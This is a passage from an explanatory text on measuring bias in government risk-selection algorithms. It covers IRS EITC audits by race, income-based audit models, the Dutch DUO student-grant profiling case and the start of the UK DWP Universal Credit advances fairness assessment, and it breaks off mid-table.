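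Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, use an invented example to show how an outcome test can mislead. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. The police search everyone whose chance is at least 10 percent. They find contraband in 75 percent of their searches of white drivers and 50 percent of their searches of Black drivers. The outcome test therefore suggests discrimination against Black drivers, although the police applied the same rule to everyone.

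Discrimination in police searches would show up in how the police treat people close to the cutoff, who are only just suspicious enough to search. The success rate is an average over everyone they search, including people far above the cutoff, so it can differ between groups simply because one group has more people at very high risk. This is called the problem of infra-marginality.

Comparing search rates as well doesn't always solve the problem. In another invented case, the police search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 percent of their searches of red drivers and 44 percent of their searches of blue drivers. Both comparisons suggest a bias against red drivers. That would be correct if the police searched red drivers whose risk of carrying contraband was at least 30 percent and blue drivers whose risk was at least 35 percent. But the same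 four figures could arise from a bias against blue drivers, with the threshold still 30 percent for red drivers but only 25 percent for blue drivers, if it was easier to tell guilty from innocent drivers in the blue group.

Gaebler and Goel (2024) proved in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that if the two comparisons point the same way, the conclusion is correct as long as the groups' risks differ in a sufficiently regular pattern. Roughly, risk must be about as hard to judge in one group as in the other. This was approximately true in their data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches.

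It may not be true of EITC audits, since the IRS has less complete birth records for Black claimants' children. Missing replies also make the success rate of these audits unreliable. If Black taxpayers reply less often, their audits will seem more successful than they are, which could hide a lower standard of suspicion for auditing them.

Differences in risk between groups can also affect a comparison of taxpayers with the same errors. In an invented example, Groups A and B each have 10,000 claimants. The agency can see that 400 people in Group A and 100 in Group B have a 50 percent chance of an error, while everyone else has a 5 percent chance. It audits all the high-risk people and nobody else.

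| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 4% | 1% |
| Audits that find an error | 50% | 50% |
| Audit rate among people with errors | 29% | 9% |
| Audit rate among people without errors | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The agency applies the same standard to both groups, and the outcome test correctly finds no difference. But Group A has a higher audit rate among both people with errors and people without them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues more generally that such differences often reflect how risk is distributed more than the quality of decisions.

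Black claimants are audited more often than non-Black claimants with the same errors, so larger errors can't be the only reason for the gap. The IRS may still have used its information well, because Black claimants' errors might be easier to predict from a tax return. To test that, researchers have to rank returns using the information the IRS has and see whom the ranking would select.

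## Simulating other ways of choosing returns

Elzayn and colleagues simulated other rules for choosing returns and compared the results with the actual audits, a method called counterfactual selection. They did this only for people who claimed the EITC, since most of the racial gap in audit rates arises among them.

To avoid the selective labels problem, the team treated the EITC returns from the research audits of 2010 to 2014 as if they were the whole population of claimants.

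### How the simulation works

For each rule, the team followed the same steps:

1. It gave every return a score under the rule.
2. It sorted the returns from the highest score to the lowest.
3. It "audited" returns from the top down until it reached a chosen share of all claimants. The main results use 1.45 percent, the share that the IRS actually audited.
4. It added up the errors that the research auditors had found on the selected returns, which gave the amount the rule would have detected.
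5. It used the race probabilities to estimate the audit rates of Black and non-Black claimants.

Each return counted in proportion to the number of taxpayers it represented.

In an invented example, five returns each represent the same number of claimants, and the agency can audit one in five.

| Return | Race probability | Total underreporting | Overclaimed credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $20,000 | $3,000 |
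| 2 | 0.8 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | 0.2 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | 0.7 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 0.2 | $0 | $0 |

The five claimants' probabilities of being Black add up to 2, so the returns count as two Black claimants and three others. If the agency ranks returns by total underreporting, it audits return 1. The weighted audit rate is 0.1/2, or 5 percent, for Black claimants and 0.9/3, or 30 percent, for others. If it ranks them by overclaimed credits, it audits return 2, and the rates become 40 percent for Black claimants and 7 percent for others. The taxpayers, their errors and the number of audits are the same in both cases.

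### The four simulated rules

An algorithmic objective is the quantity that a selection algorithm is built to find. Elzayn and colleagues compared two objectives. One was total underreporting from any kind of error, and the other was refundable credit overclaims, the amounts of credits that taxpayers claimed but were not entitled to. They counted overclaims of the EITC, the Additional Child Tax Credit and a credit for college costs, the three credits that the federal budget office treats as high priorities for reducing improper payments.

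For each objective, they simulated an oracle and a prediction rule. The oracle ranks returns by their true errors, which no agency could know before an audit. The prediction rule ranks them by an estimate based on information the IRS has when it chooses returns.

The estimates came from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each sorting returns by a series of yes-or-no questions. The inputs included wages and other income, deductions, and warning flags about the dependents on the return, but not race, sex, age or location. The team split the returns at random into five parts, trained the model on four and scored the fifth, then repeated this until every return had a score from a model trained without its audit result.

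The table gives the weighted estimates of the audit rates, in percent.

| Rule | Black claimants | Other claimants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00 | 1.04 | 1.96 |
| Total underreporting, oracle | 0.74 | 1.63 | −0.89 |
| Total underreporting, prediction | 0.45 | 1.71 | −1.26 |
| Credit overclaims, oracle | 2.31 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Credit overclaims, prediction | 2.84 | 1.09 | 1.75 |

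If the IRS had looked for the largest total underreporting, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others at every audit rate the team tried, from 0.1 to 3 percent. When the team ranked returns by credit overclaims instead, Black claimants had the higher audit rate. The linear estimator produced gaps in the same directions.

The results also show that the IRS's need to rely on predictions from tax returns doesn't by itself explain the actual gap. Ranking returns by predicted total underreporting did not put more Black claimants at the top of the list.

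### Why the objective reverses the gap

Rules with different objectives pick people who made different kinds of errors, as this table of the selected returns shows.

| Selected returns | Total, oracle | Total, prediction | Credit, oracle | Credit, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average underreporting | $22,578 | $10,164 | $9,595 | $5,952 |
| Average credit overclaim | $3,909 | $2,174 | $8,191 | $5,144 |
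| Wrongly claimed dependent | 27% | 4% | 80% | 33% |
| Wrongly filed as head of household | 18% | 4% | 71% | 62% |
| Underreported business income | 86% | 84% | 27% | 31% |

Head of household is a filing status with lower tax rates, mainly for unmarried people who support a child or another relative.

An audit can recover only up to the maximum amount of a credit, but there is no such limit on the tax it can recover from hidden income. Some EITC claimants earn a good deal from a business or contract work but report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. When an auditor corrects one of these returns, the taxpayer loses the credit and also owes tax on the hidden income. A rule based only on credit overclaims leaves out that tax, so it ranks these returns too low for their total error.

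The two kinds of error are also distributed differently by race. The table shows the weighted estimates from the research audits, as a percentage of each group's EITC claimants.

| | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a dependent | 73.0 | 69.4 |
| Wrongly claimed a dependent | 26.6 | 16.3 |
| Wrongly filed as head of household | 33.5 | 19.3 |
| Underreported business income | 15.9 | 18.1 |
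| Among the top 10% of business underreporters | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Among the top 1% of business underreporters | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Black claimants were only slightly more likely to claim a dependent, but considerably more likely to claim one wrongly. Non-Black claimants were about twice as likely to be in the top tenth of business underreporters. That top tenth makes up a little under 2 percent of all claimants, slightly more than the share the IRS audits. A rule that targets the largest total errors can therefore draw most of its audits from this group.

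Black claimants can have larger errors in general and still face fewer audits under a rule that selects returns with large errors. Their errors are concentrated in the upper part of the range, but an audit rate of 1.45 percent covers only the very largest errors, where non-Black claimants are overrepresented.

### Marriage and the rules on claiming children

Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the eligibility rules contribute to racial differences in errors about children, though they did not study the causes. Suppose a man lives with his girlfriend and her son and pays most of the household's bills. If the couple marries, the boy becomes his stepson, and they can claim him on a joint return. Otherwise, the man can't claim the boy for the EITC, however much he pays, because the boy is not related to him in any of the listed ways.

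Black Americans have lower marriage rates, so more Black families face this situation. The team also cites research finding that Black children are more likely to live in families whose tax situation is complex or ambiguous. Someone who supports a child every day can easily assume the child counts. Congress wrote these rules and the IRS can't change them, but the IRS decides how much of its auditing to devote to such errors.

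### Whether the IRS's objective causes the gap

Elzayn and colleagues concluded that the IRS's choice of objective is an important cause of the gap among EITC claimants. The simulated audit rates support this conclusion only if the IRS is in fact looking for overclaimed credits and is free to look for something else. The simulated rules must also be similar enough to the IRS's real rules, which are confidential, for the comparison to apply.

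Public documents support the idea that the IRS looks mainly for credit errors. GAO's *IRS Return Selection* (2015) describes the DDb as a tool for checking eligibility for credits. The DDb's outside records cover child custody, births and prisoners, and would do little to reveal a contractor's hidden earnings.

However, the IRS may never have deliberately decided to rank credit errors above hidden income. GAO found that the division in charge of these audits had no established objectives for selecting returns. Its performance measures covered the results of audits rather than the choice of whom to audit. In its 2024 report, GAO identified the DDb's main performance measure as the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the return unchanged. IRS officials said that in recent years they had planned the audit workload to bring in or protect as many dollars as possible. But maximizing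 dollars among returns flagged for doubtful credits still produces mostly credit audits.

Elzayn and colleagues also tested whether the actual audits were consistent with targeting overclaimed credits. They built simpler versions of their two prediction rules, using the 40 most important inputs, and scored EITC claimants for 2014. The audit rate was strongly related to predicted credit overclaims and much less so to predicted total underreporting. This is better evidence of a credit objective than the similarity between the simulated gap (1.75 points) and the actual gap (1.96), because two rules can produce the same gap while choosing different people.

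The IRS has some freedom to change its objective. According to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress does not require it to put credit overclaims ahead of other errors. Federal law on improper payments in effect sets a minimum number of research audits of EITC returns, but it does not directly restrict changes to the number of operational audits. The agency is still under pressure to police the credit. It must submit a plan every year for reducing improper payments, and IRS officials told GAO that audits have been part of that plan.

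It is harder to show that the simulated rules resemble the real ones. The simulated credit rule used largely the same information as the IRS, but it learned from research audits and predicted a dollar amount. The DDb's scoring model at the time predicted whether an audit would change the return, and learned from past audits, in which a taxpayer's failure to reply counted as a change. Since Black taxpayers reply less often, the real model may have learned to give some Black claimants higher scores than their errors justified. A simulation based on research audits would miss this.

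The size of the reversal also depends on how many business returns the IRS can audit. Choosing returns by total underreporting instead of credit overclaims would raise the share of audited EITC returns with substantial business income from 3 to 93 percent, and these returns cost much more to audit. When the team kept the actual mix of business and other returns, the total-underreporting rules selected more Black claimants than they did when the mix could change, but still fewer than the credit rules or the IRS did.

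### Separating the objective from prediction errors

The credit oracle makes no mistakes but still produces a gap of 1.08 points, which reflects real differences in who overclaims the most. When the team replaced the oracle with a prediction, the gap rose to 1.75 points. The actual gap was 1.96 points. By these figures, about 55 percent of the actual gap would remain if the IRS looked for credit overclaims with perfect information. Imperfect prediction would account for about another 34 percent, and other features of the IRS's selection process for the remaining 11 percent. This split is rough because it treats the simulated prediction rule as a stand-in for the IRS's own.

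The study's online appendix shows how prediction widens the gap. The table applies its error rates to 100,000 claimants from each group.

| Out of 100,000 claimants | Black | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by the credit oracle | 2,309 | 1,230 |
| Of these, also selected by the prediction rule | 657 | 218 |
| Selected by the prediction rule but not the oracle | 2,184 | 875 |
| All those selected by the prediction rule | 2,841 | 1,093 |

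The prediction rule missed 72 percent of the largest overclaims made by Black claimants and 82 percent of those made by others. Among claimants whom the oracle would not have selected, it selected 2.2 percent of Black claimants and 0.9 percent of others. Both differences raise the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others.

Elzayn and colleagues derived a formula for the extra gap that prediction adds:

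extra gap = (1 − c_N)(f_B − f_N) + c_N(m_N − m_B) − (c_B − c_N)(m_B + f_B)

Here c is the share of a group that the oracle selects, m is the share of those people whom the prediction rule misses, and f, the false alarm rate, is the share of everyone else in the group whom the rule selects. B and N stand for Black and non-Black claimants. With the weighted estimates, the extra gap is 1.333 + 0.132 − 0.796 = 0.669 points.

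Black claimants' higher rate of false alarms adds 1.333 points, and their lower rate of misses adds 0.132. The last term is subtracted because a rule that makes many mistakes reflects less of the real difference between the groups, and one that selected people at random would produce no gap.

A "false alarm" in this calculation is an audit of someone whose overclaim was not among the very largest, so that person may still have filed incorrectly. More than 85 percent of the returns that the prediction rule selected had overclaimed some credit. Black claimants may be more likely to have overclaims just below the oracle's cutoff, since they make more errors about dependents. A model that was equally accurate for both groups would then still produce more false alarms among Black claimants. The difference in false alarms is a reason to examine the model, but it does not prove that the model is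 less accurate for Black claimants.

### Weak data on fathers and the choice of inputs

The DDb's own measure of the risk that a taxpayer has claimed an ineligible child also has errors that differ by race. In the comparison in the previous section, research auditors placed about 29 percent of Black claimants with dependents in the high-risk group, compared with 19 percent of others. The DDb placed about 11 percent and 6 percent there. It therefore flagged far too few people in both groups, but the relative difference between them was larger, at about 1.8 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, based on rounded published figures.

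Fathers missing from birth records are one plausible source of these errors. A birth certificate is more likely to name the father if the mother was married when the child was born. Marriage rates therefore affect the gap in two ways, by influencing who may claim a child and whether the IRS can confirm a valid claim. This explanation fits the especially large gap, in percentage points, among unmarried men who claim dependents, but it is unproven because the risk measure is confidential. The IRS also uses state child custody records. Earlier research found these substantially inaccurate, but the team had no evidence on whether the inaccuracies differ by race.

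Elzayn and colleagues then tested whether different inputs would reduce the racial gap. They found that six of the 20 most important inputs to their credit prediction model differed markedly by race. When they retrained the model without those six, it performed about as well at the actual audit rate, and the gap was substantially smaller.

This can happen because an input may improve predictions for claimants in general but do little to identify the few returns at the top of the list, the only ones the IRS audits. Because the real IRS model is different, the team did not conclude that removing the same six inputs from it would give the same result. But the experiment does show that a model can have a larger racial gap than is necessary to find overclaimed credits.

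According to GAO, the IRS's own follow-up research also named outdated models and limited data on whether children meet the residency and relationship tests as possible sources of bias. The Journal of Accountancy reported that Tom Hertz, an IRS researcher and co-author of the audit study, told a 2023 conference that unscrupulous tax preparers also contributed to the gap. Adjusting for whether a claimant used a paid preparer had left the gap unchanged, but that adjustment does not distinguish honest from dishonest preparers.

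### Predicting dollars or the chance of an error

An agency that has decided what kind of error to look for must also decide whether to rank returns by the expected size of the error or by the chance that there is one. Suppose one return has a 90 percent chance of a $1,000 error and another has a 30 percent chance of a $20,000 error. The expected errors are $900 and $6,000, so the second return ranks higher by expected size but lower by the chance of an error.

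In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), Black, Elzayn and colleagues studied how this choice affects taxpayers at different incomes. In the IRS's research audits, the share of taxpayers who understated their tax by more than $200 rose fairly steadily with income, and the average error was largest in the top tenth. But in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than every other group except people with incomes of nearly $1 million.

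The researchers trained models on three quarters of the research audits, including those of taxpayers who did not claim the EITC, and tested them on the rest. Each model selected the top 0.644 percent of returns, the average audit rate for 2010 to 2014. The table shows the tax that each model would have found in a year and the share of its audits that would have found no error above $200.

| Model | What it predicts | Tax found | Audits with no significant error |
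|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | True amount | $29.4 billion | 0% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Chance of an error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| Gradient boosting | Chance of an error | $4.1 billion | 4.2% |
| Random forest | Dollars | $10.2 billion | 23.3% |
| Gradient boosting | Dollars | $10.2 billion | 20.0% |

Linear discriminant analysis is a simple method similar to the one the IRS has used historically. Gradient boosting, like a random forest, combines many decision trees, but it builds each one to correct the errors of those before it.

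The random forest that predicted the chance of an error almost never audited a compliant taxpayer, but it found only about half as much tax as the older, simpler method. It selected mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes and nobody in the top fifth. Under the models that predicted dollars, the audit rate rose with income almost as it did under the oracle. These models found more than three times as much tax as the random forest that predicted errors, but at least a fifth of their audits turned up no significant error.

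Black and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to predict on lower-income returns. A model that ranks returns by the likelihood of an error then places these returns higher, even if the errors are small. High earners may have larger errors, but the evidence for each one is weaker. More accurate software can therefore shift audits toward people with modest incomes if "accurate" means rarely auditing someone whose return was correct.

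The researchers also added fairness requirements to the random forest that predicted the chance of an error. When they trained it to audit all income groups at the same rate, it found $2.75 billion in tax. The total fell to $0.69 billion when they required equal audit rates among people with errors, and to $0.53 billion when they also required equal rates among people without errors. A simpler requirement, that the audit rate never fall as income rises, cost only about $50 million. But all these versions found less than a third as much tax as the models that predicted dollars.

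The advantage of predicting dollars disappeared when the simulated agency had a fixed budget of $125 million instead of a fixed number of audits. Choosing the returns with the highest yield per dollar of audit cost sent nearly all audits to people with low incomes, because audits by mail are cheap.

These results about income don't fully carry over to race. Elzayn and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction among EITC claimants, counting any error of $100 or more. For total underreporting, predicting the chance of an error gave a larger racial gap than predicting dollars, but for credit overclaims it gave a smaller one. Other cutoffs made no consistent difference. The January 2023 version of the study had listed minimizing the no-change rate among the policies that tended to raise Black taxpayers' audit rate. The later results make that policy a less likely explanation for the racial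 gap in audits, because the IRS looks for credit overclaims.

The simulated credit rule may also match the IRS's selection less closely than it appears to. The DDb's scoring model predicted the chance that an audit would lead to a change, so the credit rule that also predicts a chance would be the closer imitation. That rule produced a gap below 1.75 points, so the IRS's data, past audit results and other programs would have to explain more of the actual 1.96-point gap.

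### Limits of the simulations

The simulated rules depend on a small number of returns. Even if all 71,878 research audits had covered EITC claimants, selecting 1.45 percent of them would give only about 1,040 returns before weighting, and the real number is smaller. Elzayn and colleagues measured this uncertainty by repeating the calculations on 100 random resamples. Estimates for the smallest groups can still be unreliable. For example, the linear estimator put the share of Black claimants who were among the top 1 percent of business underreporters at −0.01 percent, an impossible value.

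The race probabilities may also be too low for well-off Black people. If they are, the total-underreporting rules would audit more Black claimants than the table shows, because many of the business owners those rules select have high true incomes. The error would have to be large to reverse the result, because the estimated audit rate was more than twice as high for non-Black claimants as for Black claimants under the oracle, and nearly four times as high under the prediction rule.

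The simulations also assume that taxpayers would file the same returns under any rule. If the IRS audited fewer claims for children, more people might claim children who don't qualify. If it audited more businesses, some owners might report more of their income and others might hide it better. Elzayn and colleagues left out deterrence but recognized that policymakers might care about it, as well as about avoiding audits of compliant taxpayers and how audits fall across incomes.

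The amounts of detected tax are probably too high for ordinary audits. They come from research audits, which are far more thorough than the usual audit by mail, and they count what the auditor recommended, before any appeal and whether or not the taxpayer paid. This matters most for the total-underreporting rules, because their advantage depends on finding hidden business income, which is harder to establish by mail than a missing document about a child.

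## Dutch student grants and British benefit advances

Researchers can sometimes measure a disparity without estimating anyone's race from a name. The Dutch student finance agency and the British benefits department both used an algorithm to help choose whom to check, and neither had usable records of ethnicity. In the Netherlands, the national statistics office supplied ethnicity data, and a research team also tried a method that doesn't need it. The British department relied on information from claimants, which in 2025 was enough to test its model for disparities by age but not by race.

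### How DUO chose students for home visits

The Education Executive Agency (DUO) pays student grants in the Netherlands. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, so a student can gain by registering at another address while still living at home. In higher education the difference was set at €165 a month from September 2023. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO looked for such cases in four steps:

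1. A formula gave every recipient of the larger grant a risk score.
2. Staff worked down a list for each region, starting with the highest scores, and chose students to check.
3. An outside firm visited the chosen addresses unannounced and sometimes questioned the neighbors.
4. DUO decided whether the student had misused the grant. If so, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula in full:

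score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education and is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 is a number of points that is higher for younger students and for those who live closer to their parents' address. R3 adds at most 30 points when the ages in DUO's records and the municipality's do not match in certain ways.

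An 18-year-old at the lowest vocational levels who lives 800 meters from her parents gets 1.2 × 100 = 120 points. A 22-year-old university student who lives 100 kilometers from his parents gets 0.8 × 15 = 12 points. DUO treated 60 points or more as high risk. If it did not know the parents' address, it set the score to zero and the risk to "unknown."

According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), the developers based the formula on their experience and "common sense." DUO did run two small random checks, in 2014 and 2017. It later hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that examines algorithms for bias, which used the checks to test the criteria in *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The checks gave some support for using distance, but not enough for using age or type of education.

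The staff who chose from the list had further instructions to leave out student houses and care institutions, and to consider the floor area per resident, whether the student was registered with relatives, and how far away the parents lived. Distance therefore counted in both the risk score and the manual selection. In 2014, students registered in the same postal code as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a home visit.

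### Why the court cases could not prove a disparity

In June 2023 Dutch journalists published a survey of lawyers who had defended students accused of misusing the grant. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* reports that 32 of the 70 lawyers approached gave information on 376 court cases. The lawyers said that 367 of the students, or 98 percent, had a migration background.

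A DUO spokesman replied that the agency did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on that basis, DutchNews.nl (2023) reported. He also said DUO had not formally evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012. It saw no reason to do so after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch state wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

The 98 percent figure was a strong warning but could not establish how DUO selected students. More than half the lawyers did not reply, and those with striking caseloads may have been more willing to do so. The lawyers also judged their clients' backgrounds themselves. Most importantly, court cases involve only students whom DUO selected, visited and penalized, and who then sued. The survey had no comparable figure for students whom DUO selected and cleared, or for those it never checked.

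The education ministry next commissioned a report from the accounting firm PwC, *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs*, which used migration statistics by postal code. The ministry then acknowledged that students were more likely to get a home visit if they lived in neighborhoods with many residents of migrant origin or had surnames that did not sound traditionally Dutch (Times Higher Education, *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*, 2024). These comparisons used neighborhood and surname more crudely than BISG, which combines them. On March 1, 2024, the government apologized for indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. It still had no reliable figure for the size of the gap.

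### Group totals from the statistics office

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, holds records of where residents and their parents were born. In May 2024 it combined these with DUO's files on more than 300,000 grant recipients from several years. It returned only totals, such as the number of students of each origin in a given risk category. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people, so DUO never learned any individual's origin.

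In Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which analyzes the totals, a student has a migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside the Netherlands. Students with a non-European background made up this share of each group:

| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 22.0% | about 39% |
| Scored as high risk | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Visited at home | 63.2% | 69.1% |
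| Visited, no misuse found | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| Visited, misuse found | 86.3% | 75.8% |

The 2014 figures cover 248,650 students and the 2019 figures 50,230, most of them in vocational education because new students in higher education no longer received the grant.

In 2014 the formula scored students with a non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often, at a rate of roughly 3 percent compared with roughly 0.5 percent for students of Dutch origin. Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit in which staff found nothing wrong.

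The formula produced a gap because its inputs were correlated with origin. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 63.3 percent of those at the lowest vocational levels but 13.2 percent of university students. They were 42.1 percent of those living within a kilometer of their parents but 11.1 percent of those living more than 50 kilometers away. Age narrowed the gap, since these students were older on average and older students scored lower, but not enough to close it.

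Staff selection added more to the gap than the formula did. Among students scored as high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to choose those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Among low-risk students the ratio was 1.8. The overall ratio was 6.2, and the totals imply it would have been about 1.7 if staff had chosen the same share of each origin group within each risk category. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It noted that the instructions, such as the one to skip student houses, could have caused the difference, but did not investigate how it arose.

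In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be scored as high risk, but staff selected them 3.6 times as often. An audit of the formula alone might have missed this disparity. The 0.9 ratio also masks a difference within the non-European group. Many students born outside Europe fell into the "unknown" category because DUO had no address for their parents, while children of non-European migrants remained overrepresented among the high scores.

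### Whether misuse was more common

By the totals above, DUO found misuse in about 60 percent of its 2014 visits to students with a non-European background, compared with about 17 percent of its visits to everyone else. If anything, an outcome test would suggest that DUO visited the students with a non-European background on stronger suspicion.

That result depends on the accuracy of DUO's findings, however. The law had lowered DUO's burden of proof, so a few conversations with neighbors could be enough to find misuse. Erasmus Magazine reported that students won one in four of the court cases. Algorithm Audit could not test whether the visits were fair. If DUO required less proof for one group, that group's apparent rate of misuse would rise and the selection would look justified.

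Random checks, like the IRS's research audits, could have shown whether misuse differed by origin, but DUO's found too few cases. In 2014, DUO checked 387 randomly chosen students and found misuse by 3.6 percent, or about 14 people. In 2017, it checked 293 and found misuse by 3.8 percent, or about 11. DUO's targeting found more misuse than random selection did, with its ordinary checks finding it in 38.9 percent of cases in 2014. But an agency can target misuse better than chance and still place most of the burden of its mistakes on one group.

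Students with a non-European background filed 79 to 85 percent of the objections to DUO's decisions in the four years studied. Their objections succeeded as often as those of other students. The journalists' survey was therefore right about the direction of the disparity, although its 98 percent figure reflected selection, accusation and appeal together, not just selection.

The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told parliament that the bias was even more pronounced than the government had thought, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*.

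### The regulator's decision

The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in November 2024 that DUO's algorithm was discriminatory because DUO had distinguished between students without an objective justification for its criteria. This use of personal data breached Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires such use to be lawful and fair. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, DUO had selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reported that the authority also faulted DUO for never evaluating how the algorithm worked.

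Amnesty International accepted the conclusion but thought the test behind it was incomplete. It argued that the authority should have examined each criterion against each protected ground and then asked whether a legitimate aim could justify the difference. It also argued that scoring vocational students higher discriminated by social and economic status, which the government had not acknowledged.

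If the fault lies in the missing justification, DUO could bring back a similar score with better evidence, but that might not be enough if the fault lies in the score's effect on particular groups. In October 2024 a district court annulled one of DUO's decisions because the agency had selected the student using a discriminatory risk profile. The government has since reversed the other decisions that relied on the system, and DUO now says it chooses home visits at random.

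### Looking for unusual groups without knowing anyone's origin

Few agencies have a statistics office ready to match their files, and the GDPR restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested a method that uses no protected attribute. It is a clustering algorithm, which sorts people into groups with similar characteristics, and it looks for groups whose results stand out. The researchers gave it each student's type of education, age band and distance band, and whether the formula had scored the student as high risk. It then worked as follows:

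1. It started with all the students in one cluster.
2. It took the cluster in which the high-risk label varied most from student to student.
3. It split that cluster in two, putting together students who shared the same characteristics.
4. It kept the split only if both new clusters were large enough, then returned to step 2 until it could split no further.

An algorithm that searches for unusual groups will find some by chance. To guard against this, the researchers built the clusters from 80 percent of the students and tested the differences on the other 20 percent. They also required stronger evidence as the number of clusters grew. They left out the 34,050 students whose risk was "unknown" in 2014.

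| Cluster | Students | Scored as high risk | Estimated non-European background | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, typically far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | More often in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More often vocational students close to their parents |

The algorithm had no information about students' origins. The researchers calculated the estimated shares in the fourth column afterward, from the statistics office's totals for each combination of education, age and distance. The clusters matched the earlier findings well. In the 2019 data, the method produced two clusters. In one, 46 percent of students were scored as high risk and an estimated 36 percent had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 17 and 14 percent.

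This was an easy test in one respect, because the method received the same three characteristics that the formula used. It was bound to find the students the formula scored highly, and anyone with the scoring table could have found them too. Clustering would be more useful when the algorithm is too complicated to read or the agency won't disclose it.

The clusters also don't show the migration background of the people in them. Without the statistics office, an auditor would have learned only that DUO's formula marked vocational students living near their parents as high risk. The auditor would have needed outside knowledge to link this to migration, and less than half of the students in that cluster (41 percent) had a non-European background.

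A more serious limit is that two students with the same education, age and distance always end up in the same cluster, so the method can't detect any difference in how an agency treats them. If staff had chosen students by surname within each risk category, the clusters would not have shown it directly. Most of DUO's gap arose when staff chose students, but this test examined only the scores.

The results also depend on the researcher's choices. In an earlier trial on the same 2014 data, Algorithm Audit required clusters of at least 25,000 students. The highest-risk cluster then had 27,196 members, all at the upper vocational levels, instead of 35,042 from a wider mix. Holstege and colleagues recommend the method as a starting point for human experts and say it can't establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

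### Britain's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people who have low incomes or are out of work. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025. A machine-learning model scores requests for fraud risk and refers the riskiest to staff, who decide whether to pay.

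DWP asks claimants about their ethnicity and other characteristics, but answering is optional. According to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), the department analyzes a characteristic only if at least 70 percent of people have given an answer other than "prefer not to say." The claimants whom the model had marked as high risk did not reach that level, so DWP did not use their answers. Of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, it tested only age, which it could work out from dates of birth.

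A minimum response rate makes sense because missing answers can create a false gap or hide a real one. In an invented example, the model refers 100 of 1,000 people in each of two groups. In both groups, 70 percent of all claimants answer the ethnicity question, but among those referred, 70 answer in Group A and only 40 in Group B. An analyst using only these answers would calculate referral rates of 10 percent for Group A and 5.7 percent for Group B, when the true rate is 10 percent for both.

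The rule leaves race untested for as long as too few people answer, however large the gap might be. People who distrust the department may be less likely to answer, so the groups with most reason for concern could be the hardest to measure. DWP could have published the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the incomplete answers. That range might have been too wide to reveal much about the gap, but it would have shown how much the missing answers mattered.

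The department added comparisons by three characteristics that it does not regard as protected: nationality, claiming as a couple and reporting an illness. Treating nationality as unprotected is questionable, because the Equality Act defines race to include nationality as well as color and ethnic or national origins. Still, comparing British citizens with everyone else does not measure gaps between ethnic groups among British citizens.

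### The two measures and the results

DWP calculated two ratios to compare each group with the largest one. Risking disparity is the share of the group's requests that the model marked as high risk, divided by the same share for the largest group. Outcome disparity is the share of those high-risk requests that staff then refused as fraudulent, divided by the same share for the largest group.

A ratio of 1 means the groups fared equally. DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio falls outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25. This is the four-fifths rule, under which one group's rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. A threshold based on the size of the difference is useful because, with so many requests, even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

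| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Confirmation ratio | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16–24 | Age 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Age 25–34 | Age 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Age 45–54 | Age 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
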